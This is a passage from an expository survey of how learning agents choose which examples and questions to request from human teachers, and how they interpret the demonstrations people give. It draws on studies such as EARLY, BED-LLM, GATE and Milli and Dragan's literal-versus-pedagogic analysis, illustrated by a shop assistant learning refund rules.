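Teachers can't easily find such cases themselves. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) notes that when a computer guesses the wrong program from someone's examples, that person must understand the program, see why it is wrong, and think of an example that rules it out, preferably along with similar programs. The shop owner can't even see which rules the assistant is considering.

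### Asking for a demonstration from a difficult start

A robot that learns by trial and error may have no list of readings to compare. Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, use the robot's surprise at its own results instead. Their method, EARLY, is for a robot that gets a numerical reward after each step and keeps an estimate of the total reward still to come. After each step, the robot can check this estimate:

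δ = reward for the step + new estimate − old estimate

This δ is the *temporal-difference error*. In the paper's navigation tasks, the robot loses 1 point per step, gains 1,000 for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for hitting something. Suppose its estimate of the points still to come is 960, and after one step the estimate drops to 900. Then δ = −1 + 900 − 960 = −61. If the old estimate had been right, the new one would have been 961 and δ would have been zero.

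EARLY scores a whole attempt by the average size of δ, ignoring its sign so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Errors of −61, +55 and −4 give a score of 40. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. It makes an attempt from a random starting point and computes the score.
2. It compares the score with those of its last 20 attempts. If the new score is among the highest (the top 35% in the easiest task) and the robot has requests left, it asks for help.
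3. It requests a complete demonstration from the starting point with the highest score in this recent history, which may not be the one it has just tried.
4. It adds the demonstration to its memory and continues training on both its own attempts and the teacher's.

Methods that build on DAgger often require the teacher to take over in the middle of an attempt. With a complete demonstration, the teacher doesn't have to stay ready for a sudden request, and nobody has to put the scene back to how it was a few moments earlier.

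The score can miss repeated failures because it measures surprise. A robot that crashes every time it starts from a certain corner may learn to predict the crash. Its prediction errors there then shrink, and it stops asking about that corner even though it still can't get out. The published procedure also keeps a starting point in the history after asking about it, so the robot may request the same demonstration several times.

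Hou and colleagues first tested EARLY with a path-planning program as the teacher and a limit of 60 demonstrations. With EARLY, the robot reached the teacher's level in the easiest of three navigation tasks after about 40,000 steps of training. It needed about 80,000 with I-ARLD, a method that asks the teacher for a few steps at a time during an attempt, and about 97,000 with DDPG-LfD, which collects demonstrations from random starting points before training. In the two harder tasks, the robot reached the teacher's level within 100,000 steps only with EARLY.

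Eighteen people then steered the robot with a joystick in the easiest task. Each person gave 60 demonstrations with each method or, with I-ARLD, the same number of steps. With DDPG-LfD, people chose the starting points themselves.

| | EARLY chooses the start | Person chooses the start | Robot asks during an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed, relative to EARLY | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Human time, relative to EARLY | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
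| Mental demand (average rating) | 4.6 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

All the differences from EARLY in this table are statistically significant. Ratings of the other kinds of workload, such as physical effort and frustration, didn't differ significantly. When people chose the starting points, they gave the same number of demonstrations but took more than twice as long, probably because they had to think about each choice.

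Nine of the 18 participants said they had tried to spread their starting points evenly. Three more began that way and then switched to random ones, two chose at random throughout, and four looked for "critical" positions with several equally good routes to the goal. All 18 had some experience with machine learning, yet they disagreed about what would help the robot. The drawback of an even spread is that it gives as many demonstrations to the easy starting points as to the hard ones.

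It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the case, because EARLY also uses a different learning algorithm from DDPG-LfD and draws half of every training batch from demonstrations. Hou and colleagues didn't test the same learner with random or evenly spread starting points, which would have isolated the effect of the choice. The savings in human time and mental demand should depend less on the learner, because people gave 60 demonstrations with both methods, however quickly the robot learned.

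EARLY also assumes that the teacher can supply exactly the case the robot requests. This is easy when the robot appears at the chosen starting point. But a shop owner asked for "a reply about a large refund" may not have one and may send a reply about €90 instead. If the customer wrote on day 8, all four rules predict that refund, so the reply would not help the assistant choose among them. Hou and colleagues suggest that an agent should also consider how likely the teacher is to produce the requested case. The shop's assistant can avoid the problem by supplying the customer's message itself and asking only for the reply.

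### Finding an input on which two programs differ

In *programming by example*, a person shows a computer a few inputs with the right outputs, and the computer writes a program that produces the remaining outputs. Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill feature has done this since 2013. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit the same examples. To choose between them, the computer can look for a *distinguishing input*, one for which two of the programs give different outputs, and ask the person which output is right.

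Le, Perelman and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, describe a spreadsheet of phone numbers that shows how this works. A person wants them all in one format and gives two examples:

| Phone number | Wanted output |
|---|---|
| 555 0122 | (033) 555-0122 |
| 033 555 6694 | (033) 555-6694 |

One program that fits the examples always writes "(033)" in front of the last seven digits. Another does so only if the area code is missing and otherwise copies the code from the input. Both give the same output for numbers that begin with 033, so the computer runs them on the other rows until it finds one where they differ, say "485 555 2210". The first program produces "(033) 555-2210" and the second "(485) 555-2210". Once the person picks the correct output, the computer discards every program that gives a different one.

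Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) built this into a tool for extracting data from text, described in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. The tool compares its top-ranked program with ten alternatives and asks about the first place where the results differ. For example, when a user wanted author names from a bibliography, it asked whether to extract "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user can also reject both options or give a new example.

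In their study, 29 people extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. Each person used a different version of the tool for each file: a basic one, one that asked questions, and one that let them browse the candidate programs in plain English. People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01) and took no longer. Browsing also seemed to reduce errors, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). People rated the usefulness of the questions at 5.4 out of 7 and of browsing at 4.2. Almost everyone used the questions when they were available, while fewer than half looked at the programs. More than 50 others started the study and dropped out, so those who finished may have been more patient than most people or liked the tool more.

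The first case on which the programs disagree may not be the most useful one to ask about. Le and colleagues give each program a plausibility score. For each possible answer to a question, they find the most plausible program that would survive it, and the lowest of these plausibility scores becomes the question's score. Suppose three programs have plausibility scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A question that separates the first from the second scores 0.8, because either answer leaves a plausible program. A question that only separates the third from the other two scores 0.1, so the computer avoids asking the person to rule out a program that is almost certainly wrong. It stops asking when no question scores above a threshold.

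Le and colleagues tested this on 457 text-formatting tasks with simulated users. The computer stopped too early in two tasks and asked at least one unnecessary question in 113. Compared with users who read down the rows until they found a mistake, those who answered questions checked fewer rows in 113 tasks, the same number in 273 and more in 71. The benefit was modest, partly because most of the tasks needed only one or two examples. The threshold was also set using the same tasks, which makes the early-stopping result look slightly better than it should.

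Comparing many programs on every row of a large spreadsheet can take too long. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) groups similar inputs, takes a few from the groups and asks about the one with the highest information gain across a sample of programs. *FlashProfile* (2017) ignores the programs and asks about the input that looks least like those the person has already dealt with. This helped Flash Fill find the right program with fewer examples, but an input can look unusual even when all the candidate programs handle it the same way.

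Distinguishing inputs are also useful after a correction. *ValiAssist* (2026), a system for checking feedback on students' programs, notes that an instructor's edit shows what should change but not when the same change should apply again. If the shop owner halves one €400 refund, the assistant could next ask about a €150 refund if it is unsure whether the amount matters, or about a €400 refund for a faulty item if it is unsure whether a fault matters.

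### Cases that a language model invents

A new assistant may have no existing data to pick cases from, but a language model can invent them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and tests three versions. In the first, the model makes up examples for the person to judge, such as an email address with a plus sign. In the second it asks yes/no questions, and in the third it asks open questions.

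The study had 388 participants and three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they would accept as valid. People spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or, for comparison, writing a short description of what they wanted. In the article task, other participants judged existing examples, chosen either at random or to cover different topics. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers.

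GATE gave better predictions than people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 settings, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes/no questions did better than the descriptions in every task, though not significantly in the loaf of bread task. For the articles, open questions did significantly better than having people judge existing examples. People generally found it less demanding to answer the model than to write a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

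Invented cases worked best for email addresses, where people's descriptions were least useful. The descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all, and only the invented examples led to a significant improvement. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu". People often don't know their own rules until they see a case that tests them. For example, a shop owner who says "I never refund after 30 days" may hesitate to refuse a customer who was in hospital.

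### Scoring the model's questions

GATE tells the model to ask something informative. Later methods let the model propose several questions and calculate which would be most informative. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) had GPT-4 find which of ten products a simulated shopper wanted. Before each turn, GPT-4 proposed eight yes/no questions and judged which products fitted each answer. The method then picked the question expected to leave the least uncertainty. Over 150 tasks, the method did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions it chose itself.

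Kobalczyk and colleagues extend the idea to tasks without a fixed list of options. The model writes several possible solutions, such as programs that all fit a vague description, and chooses the question that splits them most evenly. It also subtracts from each question's value the effort needed to answer it.

An even split can be misleading if the answer wouldn't depend on what the agent wants to know. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions. The model is trying to identify a famous man born in the 20th century and considers these questions, with illustrative values in bits:

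| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the model knew the person | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The model can't predict the answer to the question about metal, so a method that looks only at the first column would rate that question almost as highly as the one about Europe. But the model couldn't predict the answer even if it knew who the man was, so it would learn almost nothing about who he is from the answer. The shop's assistant would make the same mistake if it asked what the owner's favourite ice cream is. It can't predict the answer, but the answer has nothing to do with refunds.

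Choudhury and colleagues compared their method with plain prompting and with a method that looks for an even split. The table gives the share of games that GPT-4o won, with 100 targets in each category:

| Target | Plain prompting | Even split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% |

The calculation works only if it takes earlier answers into account, so BED-LLM checks each possible target against all of them and drops any that doesn't fit. When the team removed this check, GPT-4o's success with animals fell from 93% to 25%. When GPT-4o chose from the same proposed questions without the calculation, it succeeded in 70% of the games, which is much better than plain prompting and takes far less computation than the full method.

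The advantage was smaller when the model had to learn a simulated user's taste in films. The possible tastes overlap and have no clear boundaries, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate. In this test, the model did no better than with plain prompting when it chose questions only by how unpredictable the answers were.

For open-ended requests, *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer before and after a simulated reply to each clarifying question, then picks the question that most reduces the disagreement between their answers. To avoid such calculations at every turn, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small language model to imitate a program that chooses questions by information gain. The model's success rate at working out hidden circuits rose from 0% to 93%, but the skill didn't carry over to a kind of task it hadn't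 been trained on.

Programs or language models answered the questions in all these tests of scoring. The results show that scoring finds informative questions, but a person may answer them less reliably, because people can get bored and are more likely to misunderstand a question.

### Cases that look informative but aren't

An agent that looks for cases where two possible rules give different answers can end up with a case nobody has faced. The shop's assistant might invent a customer who asks for a €99.99 refund at 11:59 p.m. on day 30. The owner can answer, but has never had to decide such a case and might answer differently tomorrow. An invented case can also distract the person answering. In one GATE transcript, a participant judging an email address remarked that its placeholder domain, "example.com", was "a bit weird".

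Mayer and colleagues avoid this by taking every distinguishing input from the user's own file. Each answer also fixes a row that the user needs anyway. But the file may not contain the case that matters later. Participants in their study were somewhat more confident in the results when the tool asked questions, but they didn't trust the program significantly more on other files. An agent could look for a real case first and invent one only if no real case separates the readings. No study described here compares real and invented cases directly, so the size of the problem is unknown.

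Other cases are *outside the teacher's competence*. The owner may know how to treat a late customer but not how to handle the customs duty on a parcel returned from abroad. EARLY assumes that the teacher performs close to perfectly from every starting point. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer wrongly or not know, but treat this as random noise and leave it out of the calculation. BED-LLM can give such questions a low score if the model correctly predicts which answers the person will be unsure of. A simpler safeguard is to let people decline to answer. Some of the questions in Le and colleagues' system offer "unknown" as well as yes and no, so the person doesn't have to guess.

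Finally, the agent may be *uncertain about something unimportant*. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the owner refunds orders over €100, or whether the owner refunds orders paid by cheque. Asking about either would give it 1 bit of information. But if the shop gets ten refund requests a year for large orders and one every five years for an order paid by cheque, and a wrong guess costs €20, then guessing costs about €100 a year for the large orders and €2 for the cheques. Methods that look for the least familiar case are especially likely to ask about the cheque. In a column of phone numbers, they might ask about an entry that reads "see notes".

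EARLY is less exposed to this because it only asks about starting points from its recent attempts, where common situations come up more often. For the same reason, it is slow to ask about rare but dangerous situations. Hou and colleagues mention a self-driving car that seldom meets an oncoming vehicle, which is much harder to handle than an empty road. If a wrong guess about a cheque cost the shop €5,000, guessing would cost €500 a year on average, and the assistant should ask about the cheque first.

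## How people teach and how to read the examples they give

The shop owner wrote the two refund replies to help customers, not to teach the assistant. They were good replies, but they make poor teaching examples because they leave out what would have happened after 90 days, which a customer with a chipped mug doesn't need to know. The assistant could have concluded more from them if the owner had picked them to teach it. An agent therefore has to consider why a person gave an example as well as what it shows.

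### Doing a task and showing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Any careful cook washes their hands after touching the raw meat. A cook who is teaching a beginner also makes sure the beginner sees them do it, because the washing shows that raw meat mustn't touch other food.

To measure such differences, Ho and colleagues had people move across a small grid of coloured tiles to a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points, which makes eight possible sets of rules. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Half just played for points. The other half also knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

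People who were only playing took short routes to the goal. Those who were teaching made detours over safe coloured tiles, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and went back and forth between two safe colours. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were only playing. Despite the teachers' detours, both groups won about the same number of points.

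People did something similar even when it seemed unnecessary. In a simpler experiment, they only had to reach one of three possible goals, so arriving there showed which goal it was. When the goal was the top right corner and another possible goal was at the bottom right, people who were teaching went up first more often than those who weren't, because moving right would have suited either goal.

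A standard algorithm that infers reward functions recovered the true rules more accurately from the demonstrations of people who were teaching, even though it assumes that everyone is just doing the task. In a follow-up, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), people watched one of these demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of judging correctly were about 1.5 times as high if the demonstrator had been teaching.

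People also seem to think about how a learner could misread them. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of orange and green beads with a single ten-bead necklace. If 0 and 1 stand for the colours and the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. But the first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while the second fits 46. People tended to make simple necklaces like the first.

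In a second experiment, learners did better with necklaces made by people than with those a model chose for having few alternative readings. This may be because people arranged the patterns from left to right and expected learners to read them that way. An agent that doesn't share such habits will miss part of what a human teacher is trying to convey.

### Two ways to read an example

An agent that reads an example *literally* assumes that the person was just doing the task. It applies Bayes' theorem:

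literal(aim | example) ∝ P(aim) × P(do this | aim)

The last factor usually comes from the model of the noisily rational teacher. A *pedagogic* reading assumes instead that the person chose the example to inform a literal reader. Ho and colleagues model this kind of teacher as

P(show this | aim) ∝ literal(aim | example)^α

so the teacher favours examples from which a literal reader would infer the right aim. With α = 0, the teacher picks at random. The larger α is, the more reliably the teacher picks the most informative example. The pedagogic reader then works backwards from this teacher:

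pedagogic(aim | example) ∝ P(aim) × P(show this | aim)

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that may use the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either route. If it isn't, the person always takes the pavement. If the robot starts with a 50% chance that grass is allowed and then sees the person take the pavement, a literal reading lowers that chance to 33%.

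But a teacher who knew that grass was allowed would probably walk on it, because that would settle the question. With α = 1, the teacher would walk on it 75% of the time, so for a pedagogic reader the chance that grass is allowed falls to 20%. With α = 5, it falls to 0.4%. If the person was just walking somewhere, the robot becomes almost certain, on very weak evidence, that grass is forbidden.

### Which mistake does less harm

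An agent often can't tell whether a person is teaching or just doing the task. Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to read the person literally. Their argument has two steps:

- A teacher picks examples that help a literal reader. A literal reader therefore does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task.
- The literal reading is the best one for someone who is just doing the task. With that person, a pedagogic reader can't do better than a literal one.

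So a literal reader does at least as well when it is wrong about the person as when it is right. A pedagogic reader that is wrong does no better than a literal one would. The proof covers any task in which the person and the robot have the same goal. It assumes that the robot makes the best use of its beliefs about the person, and that trying to teach doesn't make people's examples worse for a literal reader.

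Milli and Dragan then tested both readings on the demonstrations from Ho's coloured tiles. Their robots had to guess which of the eight sets of rules applied. As the proof predicts, a robot that read people as teaching when they were just playing did worse than one that read people literally when they were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach.

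The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so real teachers must differ from the model. One difference is that people asked to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead of the literal robot, so people must also differ from the model in other ways.

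A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' moves much more accurately, but a robot that used it was no better at guessing the rules. Predicting what people do is a different problem from working out what they want. For example, the shop's assistant could learn to predict exactly how the owner signs off without learning anything about refunds.

These results come from one small grid, and a robot that knows its teacher well might still gain from a pedagogic reading. An agent without that knowledge should start with a literal reading. It will learn somewhat less from a skilled teacher than it could, but it won't draw strong conclusions from things the person left out by chance.

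### What changes when the agent asks

When an agent asks for an example, the person knows the agent will try to learn from it, which makes it more plausible that they chose the example to teach. None of these experiments tested a learner that asks for examples. The closest evidence comes from Ho, Cushman and colleagues, who told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. This raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.14, a much smaller effect than when the demonstrator was actually teaching.

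A request also gives the teacher less choice over which example to give. If the owner picks out a refusal to a €400 customer as a good example, the assistant can take that choice as a sign that the sum matters. If the assistant asked about that customer itself, it can learn about the owner's rule only from the reply.

But the owner has probably thought about whatever the request mentioned, as Merker and colleagues assume when they weight new demonstrations. If the assistant asks how the owner handles large sums, and the owner refunds the €400 without comment, this is good evidence that refunding large sums is acceptable.

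It therefore makes sense for the assistant to read the two pasted replies literally. In a reply it requested, the assistant can assume the owner attended to the point in question, but it shouldn't read much into the rest.

### Telling instead of showing

A teacher can also state the rule. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared language with demonstration in a game for two people. The learner had eight seconds to steer around a screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. Both players could see each object's shape, colour and fill, but only the teacher could see its value. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the values of all eight kinds of object.

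In the first experiment, 208 pairs completed the game with rules at three levels of difficulty. An easy rule might be that blue objects are good, and a harder one that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good. Learners did better with language, especially on hard rules. By a rough calculation from the published regression, language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the easiest rules and 3.6 for the hardest.

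Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer rules that were too simple. For example, after seeing a teacher collect mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. A teacher writing a message can name the features and explain how they combine, while a learner watching a demonstration has to work this out.

This only works if the teacher can refer to those features. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the shapes, colours and fills from half of the teachers, who still saw the values. These teachers could only write about where the good objects were, which was little use in the next round. Learners scored lower with these messages than with demonstrations, even on the easiest rules. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because a teacher can collect the right objects without knowing what they have in common.

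The two methods also divide the work differently between teacher and learner. At moderate difficulty, teachers found demonstrations easy to give, but learners found them hard to learn from. Although the teachers were supposed to be teaching, they mostly just did the task well, getting the highest possible score in three-quarters of the demonstrations. This is another reason to start with a literal reading.

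*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern among simulated agents. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

The shop owner could write "under €100 and within 30 days" in a few seconds, but would need several well-chosen replies to convey the same rule. But the teachers in these games could see the value of every object, and people don't always know their own rules so well. In the GATE study, for example, people described valid email addresses poorly. People also leave things out. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned that triangles were worthless only later, or never. An agent that receives a rule in words should therefore check what the rule excludes.

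### What people give with and without guidance

People choose better examples if somebody tells them what a good one looks like. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, had 160 people teach a program to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. Each face had 8 or 16 features, each with two possible values. A face counted as angry if it had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, whatever its other features were.

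The program kept every definition that fitted the examples so far. A perfect teacher needs only four examples to leave it with the right definition of an angry face:

1. Show an angry face.
2. Change everything that doesn't matter and show the result, which is still angry. This proves that none of those features matters.
3. Change only the brows, so that the face is no longer angry. This proves that the brows matter.
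4. Put the brows back and change only the mouth.

The rule "under €100 and within 30 days" has the same form. The owner could teach it with two refunds that have nothing in common except that they meet both conditions, and two refusals, one to a customer who was only late and one to a customer who only asked for too much.

Half of the participants received instructions like these. The others knew only that they should teach well with few examples:

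| | No guidance | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People whose examples left only the right definition | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| People who did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Average accuracy after the number of examples a perfect teacher needs | 39% | 82% |

Without guidance, people often changed one feature at a time, even when the feature didn't matter. That may help a human learner, who could lose track if everything changed at once, but it wastes examples on this program. In other tasks, people often began with typical, obvious examples. So an agent can expect unprompted examples to be correct, but not to show where the rule stops applying.

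Looser advice also helped in another experiment, where Cakmak and Thomaz told people to make the angry faces as different from one another as possible and the non-angry faces almost angry. These people taught better than those without guidance but worse than those with step-by-step instructions, partly because they didn't know how many faces to show. Such advice is useful for tasks where nobody knows the best sequence of examples. It helped people teach a program to tell polar bears from other animals and to recognise the letter alpha drawn with a mouse.

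### Training people to teach robots

A robot that learns by copying movements needs demonstrations that are consistent as well as successful. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) trained simulated robots on sets of 30 successful demonstrations. Robots trained on consistent demonstrations grasped an object in 87.5% of attempts and inserted a peg in 62.5%. When the path, gripper angle or timing varied between demonstrations, success fell to between 0% and 12.5%.

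Sun and colleagues then tried to teach 20 novices to be more consistent. The novices moved real objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual gripper at their fingertips. Ten of them practised with visual cues that showed where to move, how to hold the object and when they were going too fast. The other ten practised the same number of times without cues. Everyone then gave 30 new demonstrations of each task, without cues, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's demonstrations. The table shows how often a real robot succeeded with these policies:

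| Task | Practice without cues | Practice with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism, before practice | 17% | 14% |
| Lift a prism, after practice | 15% | 75% |
| Lift a cube, after practice | 25% | 91% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 0% | 55% |
| Grasp an object behind an obstacle, two months later | 24.5% | 48.5% |
| Handle five kinds of fruit, two months later | 45.6% | 84.6% |

People practiced only with the prism, so they had learned something they could apply to other objects and tasks. They still had an advantage two months later, without a refresher. Practice without cues made almost no difference, probably because people had no way to tell which of their successful movements were hard to learn from.

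While practising and recording their demonstrations, another ten novices received general warnings about speed, collisions and movements the robot couldn't make. The robot then succeeded in 20% of attempts with the prism, 27% with the cube and none with the two objects. We can't conclude that training beforehand is better than live help, because the two kinds of feedback also differed in content.

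The advice to be consistent and the advice to vary the angry faces suit different learners. The face program learns by ruling out definitions, so changing the irrelevant features helps it. Sun's robot has only 30 demonstrations from which to copy a movement, and if each one follows a different path, it has too few examples of any path. Consistent demonstrations can still include more than one solution. In the obstacle task, people demonstrated routes on both sides, and the robot went on using both.

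Advice for teachers therefore has to fit the way the agent learns. The agent's developers can usually write this advice once, because it doesn't depend on what a particular person wants to teach. Sun's cues took more work, since experts had to set the path, grip and speed by hand. The study also covered only one robot and one learning method, with ten people in each group.

### What teachers can't see or remember

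Even a trained teacher has to guess what the agent has learned so far. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) rate robots by how closely their learning follows the teaching. The scale runs from robots that learn nothing from the session, to those that learn once after it or at several points during it, to those that learn continuously.

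Dallas and colleagues applied this scale to 20 studies and found that people judge a robot's learning by its visible behaviour. Some robots learned nothing and followed a script, but their gaze and responses still led people to exaggerate their own movements and adjust their timing. When robots learned only after the session, people tended to give redundant demonstrations. The sample is small and selective, and the finding about redundancy rests on only a few studies, including EARLY, where the learning methods differed too.

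An agent can help its teacher by showing what it has learned, for instance by drafting its reply to the next customer. A nod or a "Got it" from an agent that hasn't learned anything is worse than no response, because the teacher will adapt to progress that hasn't happened.

Teachers also can't see which features the agent uses. The researchers explained to participants that the program that learned about polar bears compared only the colours in the photos. Some participants still chose a panda as an animal the program might confuse with a polar bear. The two animals look alike to people, but the colours in that photo weren't similar enough to make it a close case for the program.

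People find near misses difficult to produce even with clear instructions. In the face study, they usually managed the two very different angry faces but struggled to change one feature at a time, because they had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. Many didn't notice their mistakes. Of the 80 people given step-by-step instructions, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed the instructions perfectly.

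Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person provide the two angry faces and the program then change one feature at a time, asking whether the face is still angry. This takes no more examples than a perfect teacher would need. The shop's assistant could likewise change six days to 90 in the request about the chipped mug and ask what the owner would reply.

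## Wording the request

An agent learns little from even a well-chosen case if the teacher misunderstands what the agent wants to know. The shop's assistant could pick the right customer to ask about, but if it asks "What should I do here?", the teacher might answer "Be polite." The wording affects both what the teacher thinks about and what the agent can conclude from the answer.

### Naming the doubt

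Merker and colleagues compared three ways of asking in a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, which had to carry a mug of coffee to the edge of a table. They told participants at the start that the arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. Participants then guided the arm by hand after one of three requests:

| Request | What the robot did | Change in score |
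|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Asked the person to show it how to move the mug | −0.018 |
| Current behaviour | Carried the mug the way it had learned so far, then asked the person to show it the best way | −0.016 |
| Named feature | Told the person it was uncertain how to handle, for example, distance to the laptop, and asked for a demonstration that focused on this | +0.021 |

Everyone tried all three requests. For each request, they gave three demonstrations when the robot's weak point was the laptop and three when it was the distance to people. The robot learned from these and a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. Naming the feature improved the robot's paths by about 2% of the gap between the best and worst test paths. This is a small gain, but the other two requests made the robot slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant.

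The gain depended on weighting the old and new demonstrations differently, as ASQ does. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the results no longer differed significantly. People also kept the mug about the same distance from the laptop, on average, whichever request they heard.

There is little evidence that naming the feature led to better demonstrations, but it did give the robot a good reason to assume that people were thinking about the laptop. After the other two requests, people could have been thinking about any of the four aims. Those who had watched the robot's current behaviour often misjudged which aim it was neglecting.

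The robot always named the right feature. People became less consistent on the features it didn't name, so if it had named the wrong one, they would probably have taken less care over the one that mattered. Participants had also just heard all four aims, so even those who got no guidance may have thought about the laptop. A shop owner who hasn't just read a list of possible refund rules may need the reminder more than the participants did.

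People could still misunderstand the request when the robot named the right feature. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others kept the arm as far away as they could. The distances therefore varied more between people when the robot named the feature than when it gave no guidance. The standard deviation rose from 0.062 to 0.137 for the distance to the laptop and from 0.022 to 0.099 for the distance to people. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the name. The shop's assistant would face the same problem if it wrote "I'm unsure about large sums", because the owner might reply with the largest refund the shop has ever paid or with the sum at which refunds stop.

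Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, although similar explanations did when people only had to compare two paths. Here they had to push the arm through the whole movement. Five of the 12 people preferred the named feature, five preferred to see the robot's current behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred seeing the behaviour found it easier to repair a concrete path than to respond to an abstract doubt. An agent could do both, for example by showing its draft reply and pointing to the line it's unsure of, but the study didn't test this.

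### What people ask when they are learning

People learning a task from someone else also have to word their questions. In their first experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 people learn four tasks from videos. The tasks were abstract versions of everyday ones, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew. "Making a sandwich", for example, meant stacking coloured circles in a certain order. People watched two demonstrations of each task, asked the experimenter questions and then did the task with the objects arranged differently.

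They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were feature questions, 14% were label questions and only 4% asked for a demonstration. The feature questions took the four forms described earlier, and each form leaves something different open:

| Form | Share of feature questions | Example | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it matter? | 28% | Does it matter how I grasp this? | It matters, but the learner doesn't know how | The learner can ignore it |
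| Must it be this? | 35% | Does the top circle have to be green? | Only green is right | Other colours are allowed, but the learner doesn't know which |
| May it be this? | 27% | Can I do this without tilting the block? | This way is allowed, and others may be too | This way is wrong |
| What may it be? | 10% | How far do I lower it? | The answer gives the value or range | |

An agent can choose the form of its question based on what it still needs to know. If the shop's assistant suspects that the sum is irrelevant, "Does the sum matter?" is a good question because a no would confirm this. If the assistant already knows that the sum matters, it should ask "What is the most you would refund?" Finding the limit through a series of "Would you refund…?" questions would take much longer.

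People also used objects or gestures to make their meaning clear in 59% of their feature questions, such as holding up a green circle or trying out several grips. This was more common when they were learning a movement, which is hard to describe, than when they were learning what the finished result should look like. An agent that works with text can do something similar by pasting in the customer's message or the line of code it is asking about. People's phrasing also showed what answer they expected. Someone who asks "I can use either hand, right?" is fairly sure of a yes, while "Can I use either hand?" is neutral. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot could use this difference to show how confident it is.

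These figures describe what people do, which may not be the best way to learn. The participants knew that the study would help researchers design robots' questions, and the researchers told them not to ask what the tasks were for. So the experiment doesn't show that an agent should avoid asking why. In the shop, asking "Why did you refuse?" might reveal a rule that wasn't on the assistant's list.

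### When the answer is "it depends"

In the experiment, 81% of the questions people asked called for a yes or no. Such questions are quick to answer, but the answer can leave out a condition. When the robot Simon asked its own questions in the second experiment, 17 of 18 people gave a plain yes or no to the label questions, and 15 of 18 did so for the feature questions. One person said afterwards that the question about pouring soda from different heights had no yes/no answer because "it depended". Others didn't tell Simon about their conditions because they doubted that it would understand. One of them had said yes but meant it only for a full box of cereal.

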